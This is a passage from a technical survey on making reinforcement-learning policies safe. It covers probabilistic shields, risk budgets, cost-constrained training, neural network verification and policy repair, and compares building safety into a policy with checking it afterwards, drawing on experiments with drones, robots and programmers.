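The agent may take an action if cautious behaviour afterwards would keep the total risk at or below ε. Suppose flying north along a wall carries a 5% risk of collision, and the drone can fly on safely if it survives. A shield with ε = 0.05 allows this move, and one with ε = 0.03 blocks it.

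The horizon h is usually finite, because over an unlimited horizon even a small recurring risk will almost certainly cause an accident. Engineers can set h to the length of the mission or the life of the battery. If no action meets the limit, the shield needs a fallback, such as landing or taking the least risky action available. The original shield of Jansen and colleagues avoids this problem by allowing any action whose risk is at most 1/δ times the lowest available risk. With δ = 0.5, the agent may take up to twice the minimum risk.

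### How small risks add up

This definition can let the total risk exceed the limit, as Koenighofer and colleagues illustrate with a four-step example. At each step, the agent chooses between a safe action A and an action B that carries a 10% risk of an accident. The probability of an accident over all four steps must not exceed 10%. At the first step, the shield allows B because the agent could choose A from then on and stay within the limit. If no accident occurs, the shield allows B again at the second step for the same reason, and likewise at the third and fourth. An agent that takes B every time has an accident with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

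Koenighofer and colleagues knowingly accepted this weakness. A shield could instead refuse B to an agent that has already used it, but they object that such shields are hard to compute and tend to be too strict, because they restrict an agent for past risks that did no harm. A shield could also ban B altogether, but in other models that rule may leave the agent with no action. The weakness remains common in newer work. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also ignores risks already taken, to keep the computation manageable. A 10% threshold in such a shield therefore limits the risk of each decision but not the total risk over the mission.

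To limit the risk of the whole mission, the shield has to carry a risk budget from step to step. The simplest way is to divide the budget among the steps in advance. The proof in *RECREG* uses the fact that the probability of an accident is at most the sum of the risks at the individual steps, so if the risks allowed at each step add up to no more than ε, the probability of an accident over the whole run is also at most ε.

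Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent decide how to spend the budget. They attach a "safety level" q to each state, which is the probability of an accident that the agent may still incur. Before each action, the agent assigns a level q′ to every possible next state, subject to two rules:

- The average of the new levels, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, must not exceed the current level q.
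- No state may receive a level below the lowest risk achievable from it, so an unsafe state always has level 1.

In the four-step example, the agent starts with q = 0.1. If it takes B, it has an accident with probability 0.1 and survives with probability 0.9, so the first rule requires 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · q′ ≤ 0.1. This means q′ must be 0, and the agent must choose A from then on. With an overall limit of 20%, the agent could take B twice, with q′ falling to 0.111 and then to 0.012. It could not take B a third time, because the 0.1 probability of an accident would exceed the remaining 0.012. Its total risk would be 1 − 0.9², or 19%.

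The same two rules limit the risk of an accident over a whole run. The average level never rises during a run, and every accident has level 1, so a run that starts at level q ends in an accident with probability at most q. This bound holds for every policy the agent tries during training, as long as the transition probabilities that matter for safety are correct.

Even a shield that remembers the past can't have every desirable property. An absolute shield prevents all accidents and never interferes with a policy that was already safe. Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, proved that no shield can always do both when the limit on the probability of an accident lies strictly between 0 and 1. Their counterexample also works with a drone. A gust carries the drone to the left or right of a tower with equal probability. On each side, the drone can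 take a safe detour or a shortcut that ends in a crash, and the limit on the probability of a crash is 50%. A policy that takes the shortcut on only one side obeys the limit, whichever side it is, but a policy that takes it on both sides always crashes.

When the drone is on the left and about to take the shortcut, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done on the right. Allowing the shortcut on both sides lets through the policy that always crashes, while blocking it on either side interferes with a policy that stayed within the limit. Heck and colleagues' "pessimistic" shield uses the worst case for the branches it hasn't observed. This guarantees the limit, but in their experiments the shield was as strict as an absolute one. Their "optimistic" shield uses the best case, so it never interferes with a safe policy but can exceed the limit.

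They also built a shield that learns which risks to allow. It starts by allowing only the safest actions, records what the agent proposes during each run, and allows a proposal in later runs if a calculation shows that the overall limit still holds. This shield kept the guarantee and was much less strict than the other safe shields, although it may need a large record of proposals. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues solve the tower problem differently, with safety levels that make the agent divide its budget between left and right before the gust arrives. But the agent must learn to set these levels, so nobody can simply put the shield around an existing policy.

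### Shields in simulated worlds

Koenighofer and colleagues tested both absolute and probabilistic pre-shields on their delivery drone. In the first demonstration, a second drone shared the grid, and the shield assumed this drone was trying to cause a collision. Each collision reduced the delivery drone's reward. Averaged over five training runs, the shielded agent reached a high reward in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed, and it never collided. The unshielded agent also learned to avoid the other drone and ended with a similar reward, but only after many collisions.

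In the second demonstration, each cell had its own wind direction, and the wind displaced the drone with 5% probability. The shields used a 20-step horizon and thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05.

| Shield | Route the drone learned |
|---|---|
| None | Shortest and narrowest, close to the buildings |
| ε = 0.03 or 0.05 | Between the buildings, but slightly further from them |
| ε = 0 | All the way around the building |

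Lower thresholds led to fewer collisions during training. With the two shields that allowed some risk, the policy also learned faster and earned a higher reward than with the absolute shield (ε = 0) or no shield. The absolute shield forced a long detour that lowered the final reward. Tolerating a little risk allowed a much better route, at least on this grid.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a software library that adds shields to standard training programs. In one demonstration, an agent crosses slippery tiles near lava, with a 10% chance of sliding north or south. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for falling in. Over five training runs per setting, shielded agents with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 reached a high reward early and rarely fell in. The unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout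 training. In a second world, where an adversary patrolled the grid, the unshielded agent never learned to avoid it, unlike the unshielded drone in the earlier demonstration.

These results show what a shield can do when its model is accurate. Pranger and Könighofer's software generates the model directly from the simulated world, so the two match by construction. A model for a real drone cannot be generated this way.

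### Limits on average cost

Where nobody can write down an environment model, engineers can still train with soft constraints. In symbols, the task in a constrained Markov decision process is to find the policy π that solves

maximise R(π) = E[Σ γᵣᵗ rₜ] subject to C(π) = E[Σ γ꜀ᵗ cₜ] ≤ d.

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, E is the average over runs, d is the cost limit, and γᵣ and γ꜀ are the discount factors. The most common approach turns the limit into a price λ ≥ 0 and combines both goals in one formula, the Lagrangian:

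L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d).

Training alternates between changing the policy to increase L, with λ held fixed, and adjusting λ. It raises λ if the measured cost is above d and lowers it if the cost is below. Because λ rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit, violations during training are part of how the method works.

A policy that obeys the limit can still have very bad runs, because C(π) is an average. With d = 10, a policy stays within the limit if it has zero cost in nine runs out of ten and a cost of 100 in the other. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives a small example with a limit of 0.5. The best policy within that limit chooses between two actions at random, and one of the paths it can follow has a cost above 0.5.

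A shield's risk budget is also an average, so a budget of 1% allows one accident in a hundred runs, like the earlier cost limit of 0.01 per flight. But the shield enforces its limit on every policy during training, whereas the Lagrangian only pushes the policy towards the limit. Only a limit of zero rules out individual accidents, and a shield with that limit is an absolute shield.

ProSh, the method in that paper, combines the two approaches. It has no model of the environment, but it learns to estimate future costs and uses the estimate to manage a budget. When the agent's proposed action would exceed the budget, ProSh mixes in enough of a cautious backup action to bring the expected cost within the budget.

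ProSh's inventors compared it with five other methods on six tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robots, with three training runs per method and task. TD3-Lagrangian, which uses the price method above, exceeded the cost limit on all six tasks. A refined version that adjusts the price with a feedback controller exceeded it on five. ProSh kept its average cost within the limit throughout training on the two running tasks, and after a brief initial period on two circling tasks. On the two hazard-avoidance tasks, its average cost was below the limit, but the spread between training runs extended above it. PPO-Saute, which also tracks a remaining budget, was the most consistently safe method and had the highest reward on one running task, but it got almost no reward on the hazard tasks.

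Hamel-De le Court and colleagues were testing their own method, with only three runs per task. The formal guarantee is also weaker than the results suggest. It limits the expected cost to at most the starting budget plus 2Δ/(1 − γ꜀), where Δ is the largest error in the estimate of future costs. With γ꜀ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 adds 20 to the bound, while the limits in these tasks were 5 and 10.

A shield with an exact model did better in the earlier experiments by Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall. They compared an agent shielded using their safety levels with a Lagrangian version of PPO and another soft-constraint method on six small worlds, including a Pac-Man maze with a 1% limit on being caught. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training in every world and earned more reward than both alternatives. It learned more slowly than an unshielded agent, especially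 where the shortest path was dangerous and it had to find another route.

### The cost of computing a shield

The time to compute a probabilistic shield grows in proportion to the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon. For small worlds this time is negligible, and Alshiekh and colleagues computed each of the shields they timed in about two seconds or less. Engineers compute the shield once, before training, and store the results in a table, so using it takes little more than a look-up.

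The main obstacle is the number of states. Jansen and colleagues estimated that a full model of one Pac-Man maze would have about 10⁵⁰ states, mostly because it has to record which dots the player has eaten. The dots don't affect safety, and without them about 10¹² states remain. That was still too many to process at once, so they looked only ten steps ahead and computed the shield separately for each decision, using models of roughly a million states. They also calculated the risk from each ghost separately and combined the results. This shortcut can underestimate the danger, because the best escape from one ghost may lead to another.

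For the largest maze, with four ghosts, the computation took almost six hours on one processor core. The shield raised the average score during training from −129 to 340, but the player never cleared the maze, even with it, because looking ten steps ahead wasn't enough to avoid being surrounded. In the smallest maze, with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won from 4% to 84%.

The shields for billions of states mentioned earlier depend on this kind of simplification. Pranger and Könighofer's library lists every state individually, which limits it to small models. But it removes most of the programming work, leaving the engineer mainly to write the environment model. The library can generate that model automatically only for its own grid worlds. For anything else, somebody has to decide which features of the world matter for safety and describe them in a specialised modelling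 language that few people who train policies know.

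## What can be proved about a policy after it has been trained?

Computing a shield requires a model of the environment, but checking a finished policy doesn't always. The network and a precise statement of what it must not do are enough to check a single decision, while checking whole runs also requires the environment model.

### The verification problem

A neural network policy is a function f that turns an input x, such as the cart's distance and speed, into an output f(x), such as a score for each action. The engineer specifies a set X of inputs and a set Y of forbidden outputs. The verifier must either prove that f(x) is outside Y for every x in X or return a counterexample, an x in X for which f(x) is in Y. Suppose the rule is that a drone must never fly forward when an obstacle is straight ahead. Then X contains every sensor reading that such an obstacle could produce, including noise,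 and Y contains every output in which "forward" has the highest score.

X usually has far too many inputs to check one by one, so verifiers use the structure of the network. Many networks alternate between weighted sums and a simple operation called a ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear. If we fix which ReLUs are "on" (passing their input through) and which are "off" (returning zero), the network's output is a linear function of its input.

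Take a toy network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Suppose outputs above 1.5 are forbidden. The network computes the absolute value of x, so its output y never exceeds 1, but a verifier has to prove this.

One approach is constraint solving, in which a solver writes the network as a set of equations and looks for a solution with y > 1.5. If only the first ReLU is on, y = x, and if only the second is on, y = −x. In both cases y is at most 1. If both are on or both are off, x and y must be 0. None of the four cases allows y > 1.5, which proves the rule.

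A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that avoids checking most of them. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, the solver temporarily allows a ReLU's output not to match its input, corrects the mismatches as it goes, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when necessary. This made it possible to verify networks about ten times larger than before, including prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance.

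Verifying a ReLU network is NP-hard, so probably no method can be fast on every network. The on and off states of a ReLU can stand for "true" and "false", so one can build a network that can produce a forbidden output exactly when a given logic puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle fast, and no known algorithm can do that.

Bound propagation gives up exactness for speed. The simplest version passes ranges through the network. In the toy example, each ReLU returns something between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This over-approximation includes values above 1.5, so it can't prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The calculation ignores the fact that both ReLUs receive the same x and can't both be large.

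Better verifiers keep track of x by bounding each ReLU with a straight line. For x between −1 and 1,

ReLU(x) ≤ (1 + x)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2.

Adding the two gives y ≤ 1, which proves the rule without looking at any cases.

Splitting the input also tightens the bounds, because fewer ReLUs can switch between on and off within each smaller piece. For x between −1 and 0, the first ReLU is always off and the second returns at most 1, so even simple ranges give y ≤ 1. The same holds for x between 0 and 1. In large networks, straight-line bounds are loose too, so modern verifiers compute bounds, split the pieces that remain undecided, and repeat. The verifier in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics card, although the number of pieces still grows exponentially in the worst case.

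This verifier won the field's 2025 competition, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, got none if it ran out of time, and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers often didn't know the right answer, so when tools disagreed, they accepted a claimed violation only if it came with a valid counterexample. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but relying on a verdict of "safe" that comes without a checkable proof means trusting the software that produced it.

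### One decision or a whole run

Suppose a trained policy for the cart from the safety game accelerates at d = 5 and v = 2. A verifier checks the rule that no move may take the cart past the wall. The cart moves three cells and ends up two cells from the wall, so this decision passes.

But d = 2 at speed 3 is one of the states marked in the safety game. The best the cart can do is slow to 2 and reach the wall. That move also passes the check, but the cart crashes on the next one. The one-step check fails only at the wall, where no action can help, although the mistake happened two moves earlier.

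A one-step check can catch the mistake if it uses the rule from the safety game, which requires 6 cells for speed 3. A policy that obeys this rule throughout the safe region never leaves that region, so checking individual decisions is enough to prove whole runs safe. But someone must first find the safe region or a barrier function. Marzari and colleagues point out that such certificates shift the verification work rather than eliminate it, because a certificate that is itself a neural network also needs a proof.

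Without a safe region, the verifier has to follow the policy through time by computing reachable sets:

1. Start with the set of all possible starting states.
2. Compute bounds on the actions the policy could choose anywhere in this set.
3. Use the environment model to compute a set that contains every state these actions could lead to.
4. If this set contains an unsafe state, stop without a proof. Otherwise, return to step 2 with the new set.

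*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) alternates between the policy and the dynamics in this way. It also covers the time between decisions, since a vehicle could clip an obstacle after one decision and be clear of it by the next. The procedure normally proves safety only up to a fixed number of steps. But if a new set of states lies entirely inside the previous one, the system can't reach anything new from there, and the proof holds for unlimited time.

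Computing exact reachable sets is intractable for nonlinear systems controlled by neural networks, according to *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025), so verifiers use simpler shapes that contain those sets. The simplest is a box, with a range for each variable. Suppose the cart could be one cell from the wall at speed 1 or three cells away at speed 3. Both states are safe. The smallest box around them covers distances 1 to 3 and speeds 1 to 3, so it also includes the state one cell from the wall at speed 3, where the cart can't avoid a crash. The verifier then reports a possible crash that no real run would produce.

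These errors grow with the horizon because each step starts from the enlarged set produced by the previous one. If each step made the set 10% too wide and the errors multiplied, the set would be about 117 times too wide after 50 steps. Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces reduces the error, but the computation must then be repeated for each piece.

Another remedy is to treat several steps as one large calculation. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) calls this approach "symbolic" and the step-by-step approach "concrete". A symbolic calculation doesn't have to replace the true set with a box after every step, but it has to handle a copy of the network for each step, which takes more computation. In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), the complexity of the exact sets grows with the number of ReLUs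 that could be either on or off. That number depends on the size of the network, the size of the starting set and the number of steps.

### What current tools cover

Marzari and colleagues' survey, from July 2026, sorts the available tools by which networks they work on, how far ahead they check and what they guarantee. A tool is sound if every policy it reports as safe is safe under the tool's assumptions. It is complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Probabilistic tools are neither sound nor complete, but they can bound the chance of a violation.

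| Type of policy | Single decisions | Whole runs |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network, which has no memory | Many tools, some both sound and complete | Reachable sets or barrier functions, if the dynamics are known |
| Recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step | Robustness to small input changes over a fixed number of steps | A few methods with strong assumptions and poor scaling |
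| Transformer, which processes a history of varying length | Sound bounds, not yet ready for trained policies | Open problem |
| Team of agents | Each agent separately | Open problem |

Recurrent networks are hard to verify because their decisions depend on memory as well as the current input. A verifier that allows every conceivable memory will find counterexamples that no real history could produce, and nobody has a good way to describe only the possible memories. Transformers use operations that are not piecewise linear, so the case-by-case method above does not work on them. Developers mostly rely on behavioural tests for language models, which are transformers.

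Even the strong results come from small problems. Marzari and colleagues compared the tools on small, fully connected ReLU policies for tasks such as balancing a pole and landing a simulated spacecraft. Bound propagation outperformed exact solvers as the number of questions grew. The tests covered only single decisions under sensor noise, and the field has no standard benchmark for whole runs.

Some newer tools look for every input that leads to a forbidden output, which is more useful for repairing a policy than a single counterexample. Exact methods are slow. One took 6,352 seconds on a small aircraft network. On the same network, a method called PREMAP covered 90.8% of the unsafe inputs in 12.8 seconds without including any safe ones, and a probabilistic method covered 90.5% in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%.

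### What the checks have found

For an early large-scale test, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, wrote 42 safety properties for 31 Atari video games, such as "don't lose lives" or, in a game about crossing a road, "duck avoids cars". They tested six agents that other researchers had trained to score well. Their program had no equations for the games, so it ran the emulator from every randomised start and followed each agent through every resulting run.

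All six agents violated 24 of the properties. Only four properties held for every agent, and an agent that acts at random satisfies those four more than half the time. Some agents met difficult properties such as "don't die" but broke simple ones such as "don't walk out of bounds". Nobody had trained them to obey these rules, so we can infer little from the result about what training for safety could achieve. It does show that a high score is poor evidence that an agent obeys a rule that isn't part of its reward.

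Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar gap. They trained more than 250 agents to steer a particle around obstacles and selected the five best. None of the five collided in 100 trials, but a verifier found inputs for each of them that led to a collision. An agent might never meet such an input in practice, but here the danger was real, since the same agents had collision rates between 0.21% and 0.62% in another experiment. A hundred trials without a collision only support an upper bound of about 3% on the collision rate, so the first test could easily have missed rates this low.

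*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines a constraint during training with a check afterwards. A simulated wheeled robot drives to a goal in a 10-by-10-metre arena with eight obstacles, and it receives a penalty at every step that brings it within half a metre of one. The paper's method, VIA, limits the average penalty in the worst 10% of runs, whereas ordinary soft constraints limit the average over all runs.

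After training, a reachability tool computes bounds on the speed and turning rate the network could choose if its inputs were slightly wrong. A second program picks nine combinations of speed and turning rate within these bounds and simulates each for one control interval. The state passes if none of the nine leads to a collision. Only the bounds on the actions are proved. He et al. say that the nine samples are not a formal proof of closed-loop safety, since an action between the samples could still cause a collision, and the simulation ends after one interval.

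| Training method | Runs that ended in a collision | States that passed |
|---|---|---|
| VIA, limit on the worst 10% of runs | 1.7% | 99.1% |
| RCPO, limit on average cost | 4.0% | 97.4% |
| TD3, no limit | 15.0% | 98.4% |

He et al. conclude that the check detects risks that average cost does not show. RCPO had a lower average cost than VIA, 1.17 against 1.52, but fewer of its states passed the check and it collided more often. The result for TD3 undermines this conclusion, because TD3 had the second-highest share of passing states among the seven methods compared but crashed in 15% of its runs.

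The share of passing states is a weak measure of safety because most states in a run are harmless and a single bad state is enough to cause a crash. Even in the VIA runs that ended in a collision, 94.4% of states passed. The timings reported by He and colleagues imply about 90 states per run, so an overall pass rate of 99.1% means almost one failed state per run on average.

He and colleagues also tested VIA on a real robot in 500 trials. Collisions rose from 1.7% to 8.0%, while the share of passing states hardly changed, from 99.1% to 99.2%. They take the stable share as evidence that the policy kept its safety margins in the real world. But collisions more than quadrupled, so the check missed whatever caused them. The check was also slow, at 2.5 seconds per state, even though they had limited the network's hidden layers to 26 units to make it feasible.

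### After a failed check

When a policy fails a check, the engineer has a counterexample or an unfinished proof, and still has to fix the policy. The obvious response is to train it further on the situations where it failed. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) sampled 1,000 runs of a pole-balancing policy and estimated a 21% to 48% probability that it would break its safety rule. They then trained it further from starting states that were likely to lead to regions where its safety was in doubt, and the range fell to between 10% and 15%. After the same amount of ordinary training, it was between 21% and 43%. Choosing the training situations clearly helped, but a policy that fails in at least one run out of ten is still far from safe.

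Corsi and colleagues leave the policy unchanged and put a shield only around the regions where it might fail. A fast sampling method first divides the input space into regions that look safe and regions that contain a counterexample. A sound and complete verifier then checks every region that looks safe and reclassifies any in which it finds a violation. This can leave some 60,000 unsafe regions, which a clustering program merges into fewer, larger ones. The larger regions may include some safe inputs, so the shield may switch on when it isn't needed, but it never stays off when it is needed.

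This saves a lot of time if the shield is slow. The shields in the previous section only look up a table, but this one handles continuous inputs and has to solve logical formulas at every step. When it was always active, the particle agents ran 31 to 40 times slower than without a shield. When the verified regions were exempt, it was active 29% to 45% of the time, and the agents ran 13 to 22 times slower. Verification took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per agent, but only once. For a second task, robot navigation without a map, Corsi and colleagues skipped the formal verification to save time, so the guarantee there is only probabilistic.

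### Repairing a policy locally

Kresse and colleagues build the correction into the policy itself. Their method, ReachECO, works on controllers that divide the state space into cells and choose the same action everywhere in a cell. The verifier therefore knows the action exactly and only has to over-approximate the motion. The repair proceeds as follows:

1. Compute reachable sets step by step until the controller's next action might lead to an unsafe state.
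2. Search for a different action at this point that avoids the danger.
3. If there is none, go back one step and search for an action that allows the controller to stay safe until after the point of failure. Keep going back until the search succeeds or reaches the start.
4. Combine all the repairs so that each cell still has a single action, as close as possible to the original one. Then verify again from the earliest step that the changes affect.

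In the cart example, the search would begin at the wall with speed 2, where every action causes a crash. One step earlier, at d = 2 and speed 3, every action still leads to a crash. One step before that, at d = 5 and speed 2, the cart can hold its speed and then brake in time. The repair replaces "accelerate" with "hold" in this state and leaves the rest of the policy unchanged.

Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller the ReachECO procedure returns as repaired is safe within the environment model. They also prove that the procedure always ends, though it may end without a repair. If it tries every available action, it finds a repair whenever there is one that the verifier can confirm using its over-approximations. They tested the procedure on three simulated control tasks.

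| Task | Controllers | Failures before repair | Cells changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 | 12% to 33% of runs | Cells covering 8% of states on average | Proved safe for unlimited time |
| Spacecraft docking | 3 | None for two controllers, 24% of runs for the third | 5, 0 and 3,309 | Proved safe until docked |
| Car among obstacles | 1 | None in 1,000 runs | 39 | Proved safe until the goal |

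In the cruise control task, a car has to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead. Kresse and colleagues gave ReachECO the exact set of states from which a crash is unavoidable, and it repaired and verified a controller in about 2 seconds. Each repaired controller completed 1,000 test runs without crashing. The average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861 because crashes carried a large penalty. When ReachECO was given only the definition of a collision, with full braking as the only alternative action, it took 19 seconds and changed the action in 13% of states.

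Retraining did worse on the same task. Repeatedly retraining the controllers on their failures and verifying them again produced a proof, but it required knowing which crashes were unavoidable and changed the action in 97% of states. A method given only the definition of a collision trained ordinary neural networks for another 200,000 steps, and every version still crashed in tests.

The docking task required the verifier to follow a spacecraft for more than 850 steps. One controller needed no changes because it was already safe from every starting point in the region that Kresse and colleagues wanted to certify. From other starting points, 130 metres from the dock, the same controller failed in 4.4% of runs, sometimes by breaking its speed limit. These failures don't contradict the proof, which covers only starting points inside the region.

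The car had no violations in testing, but the verifier found a possible one at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. The sampled runs had almost never visited some of these cells. Those cells may contain rare failures that testing missed, or states that exist only in the over-approximation, and Kresse and colleagues can't tell which. None of the three systems has more than four state variables, and each needed its own hand-derived bounds on its motion. Kresse and colleagues call extending the method to systems with more variables the most important remaining challenge.

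## Is a proof worth more when the policy was built to satisfy it?

A safety theorem doesn't refer to how the policy was produced. If a verifier proves the same statement about a synthesised policy and a freely trained one, anyone who accepts both proofs knows the same thing about each policy's safety within the model, even if the two behave quite differently.

Some people nevertheless treat a program's origin as a reason to trust it. One claimed benefit of building programs step by step, listed by Runge and colleagues, is that programmers and users trust the program because a formal method created it. Where a valid proof applies, origin gives no further reason for trust. But it can still affect whether anyone obtains a proof, how the policy behaves where the model or specification is wrong, and how likely the proof is to contain a mistake.

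### What construction adds

For a finite model, the backward iteration either finds a safe policy or shows that none exists. Training guarantees neither result. A counterexample refutes only the policy that failed, so a team could spend months retraining a cart to meet a rule that no policy can meet.

Building a policy to satisfy a proof makes the proof easier to get, but it doesn't make the proof worth more. The advantage also shrinks outside small finite models, where a search for a polynomial invariant can miss one that exists and a complete algorithm may be unable to finish.

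Someone who builds safety into a policy can also choose a form that is easy to prove, but so can someone who trains a policy and plans to check it afterwards. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (Brugger, Denis and Müller, 2025) analysed interviews with 29 people who prove programs correct. One said that the structure of code "helps immensely to verify it". Five reported rewriting code to make a proof succeed, and nine had to change code because their tool didn't support some feature of it. Verifying a finished program can therefore involve rewriting parts of it. One interviewee recalled engineering teams that refused to accept generated code because they found it unreadable. Most of the interviewees were researchers, and many had developed the tools they used, so their views may not be typical of industry.

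Only a constraint that acts during training can prevent accidents during training. A shield's guarantee covers every policy the agent tries, whereas a later proof covers only the network that the verifier examined. If the policy keeps learning after deployment, each update changes the network and the old proof no longer applies. The shield's proof still holds because it never depended on the network. Programmers have a similar problem, and the difficulty of keeping proofs up to date as software changes came up in 12 of the 29 interviews. The shield loses this advantage if all training takes place in a simulator and the engineers then freeze the policy.

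### What a separate check adds

A synthesised policy inherits any mistake in its specification. Suppose the cart's sensor sits one cell behind the front bumper and measures the distance d to the wall, and the designer requires d ≥ 0. The synthesised policy may then stop at d = 0, with the bumper already in the wall, and a proof against the same rule will succeed. A second team working from the physical cart might require d ≥ 1 instead. Its verifier would report the stop at d = 0 as a counterexample, revealing that the two teams' rules differ.

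In an invented example, each team has a 5% chance of overlooking the bumper. If the teams make mistakes independently, the chance that both overlook it is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If the second team copies the first team's specification, the chance stays at 5%. If both teams read the same ambiguous document, the chance will be somewhere in between.

Separate specifications are therefore valuable, but they don't require a freely trained policy, because the second team can check a synthesised policy against its own specification in exactly the same way. A later check against the original specification isn't independent in this way. Even with two specifications, both teams may leave out the same requirement. One of Brugger and colleagues' interviewees said that after a successful proof "you have to know that your specification is good". Some practitioners compare specifications with existing documentation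 or concrete test cases, while others review them by hand, which is error-prone.

Another argument for free training is that a policy optimised under a rule tends to act at the limit of what the rule allows. If the most rewarding action breaks the rule, and the reward falls steadily with distance from that action, the best permitted action lies on the boundary. A cart that earns reward for speed will accelerate to speed 3 as soon as the rule allows it, at 6 cells from the wall. If its sensor reads one cell too many, it accelerates at 5 cells, and no later braking can prevent a crash. A cart that always keeps one spare cell would still avoid a crash with the same sensor error.

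Free training doesn't pull the policy towards the limit, because the limit plays no part in it. But the margin it leaves is accidental and may be tiny or negative. Repairing a policy after a failed check brings the pull back. Kresse and colleagues' method, for example, chooses new actions as close as possible to the old ones. An explicit margin is the better remedy. A builder can require the spare cell from the start, and a verifier can test any policy against the full range of sensor errors. Both make the cart somewhat slower.

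Performance is also an argument for checking later, since a check leaves the policy unchanged while a shield may slow it down or force detours. But much of this lost performance comes from the safety rule itself. To pass a zero-risk check on the same model, a freely trained drone would need a route as cautious as the one the zero-risk shield forced. Building safety in reduces performance further when the builder uses a smaller region than necessary, replaces a good network with a simpler program, or adds slow calculations to every decision.

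Planning for a later check can reduce performance too. He and colleagues had to keep their robot's network small so they could check it, which limits what the network can learn. If the check fails, somebody has to change the policy or do without the proof.

### Where the two routes merge

Counterexample-guided synthesis combines both approaches. It builds a policy to satisfy a specification, but the proof comes from checking a finished candidate. If ordinary training had produced the same candidate, the verifier would have run the same check and produced the same proof.

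Stepwise programming also contains many small checks. In the tool CorC, a programmer refines a specification into code one statement at a time, and a prover called KeY checks each step. *Correctness-by-Construction for Correct and Secure Software Systems*, Runge's doctoral thesis on CorC (2023), added a rule that lets the programmer fill a gap with a block of code of any length and then prove the whole block. The block can be an entire method, the unit into which Java programmers divide their code, and in that case stepwise construction is the same as verifying code after it is written.

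*Re-CorC-ing KeY*, by Bordis, Cleophas and colleagues, describes a tool that lets programmers switch between the two approaches. A programmer can import existing Java code into CorC, prove it step by step and export it again, while verifying other parts of the same project with KeY alone.

The methods along this range differ in how much a builder produces between checks. A shield checks one action at a time, a counterexample loop checks one candidate policy at a time, and post-training verification checks the result of the whole training run. Frequent checks make it easier to locate a mistake, but the final theorem can be the same for all of these methods.

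### Experiments with programmers

Construction might still help people prove a theorem, even if it doesn't make the theorem stronger. Runge and colleagues tested this in 2019 with ten students at the Technical University of Braunschweig, six of whom had three to seven years of programming experience in industry. Each student solved one task with CorC and another by writing ordinary Java and then verifying it with KeY. The tasks were to find the position of the largest number in a list and to compute a quotient and remainder without division. Each task needed fewer than ten lines of code, and students had 30 minutes per task.

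The researchers supplied the specifications, but the students had to find the loop invariants. A loop invariant is a statement that holds before and after every pass through a loop, and it plays the same role in a proof as a policy's inductive invariant. The tools saved the code each time a student ran the prover, giving the researchers 347 snapshots to analyse.

With later verification, eight of the ten programs were correct, and the students verified two of them. With stepwise construction, only four were correct, but the students verified three of those. Runge's thesis reports a second study with 13 students and the same two tasks.

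| State of the final code | 2019, later verification | 2019, stepwise | Second study, later verification | Second study, stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8 | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| Minor defects | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Major defects | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unfinished | 0 | 2 | 0 | 7 |

The snapshots show why so few correct programs ended with a proof. Six of the programs written for later verification had no defects when the student first ran the prover, yet none of them passed, because the invariants were wrong or too weak. Students then often changed code that was already correct. In the most extreme case, a student went through ten correct versions of a program without finding an invariant that worked. Students who used CorC changed their code less. Both groups removed a similar share of defects, 12 of 15 with CorC and 3 of 4 with later verification.

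The first study is too small to show which method is better. The methods differ by only one verified program, and even the larger gap, eight correct programs against four, could be chance. If we treat the 20 programs as independent, two equally good methods would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. One group had six students and the other had four, so each tool was used on a different mix of tasks. Familiarity may also matter, since the students already knew how to write Java but had to learn CorC's graphical editor and construction rules.

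The second study makes the difference in correct code harder to dismiss as chance, but it doesn't resolve the problem of familiarity. Runge attributes the many unfinished programs to students who had missed lectures or exercises. Neither study can test the value of an independent specification, because everyone received the same one and both methods relied on the same prover.

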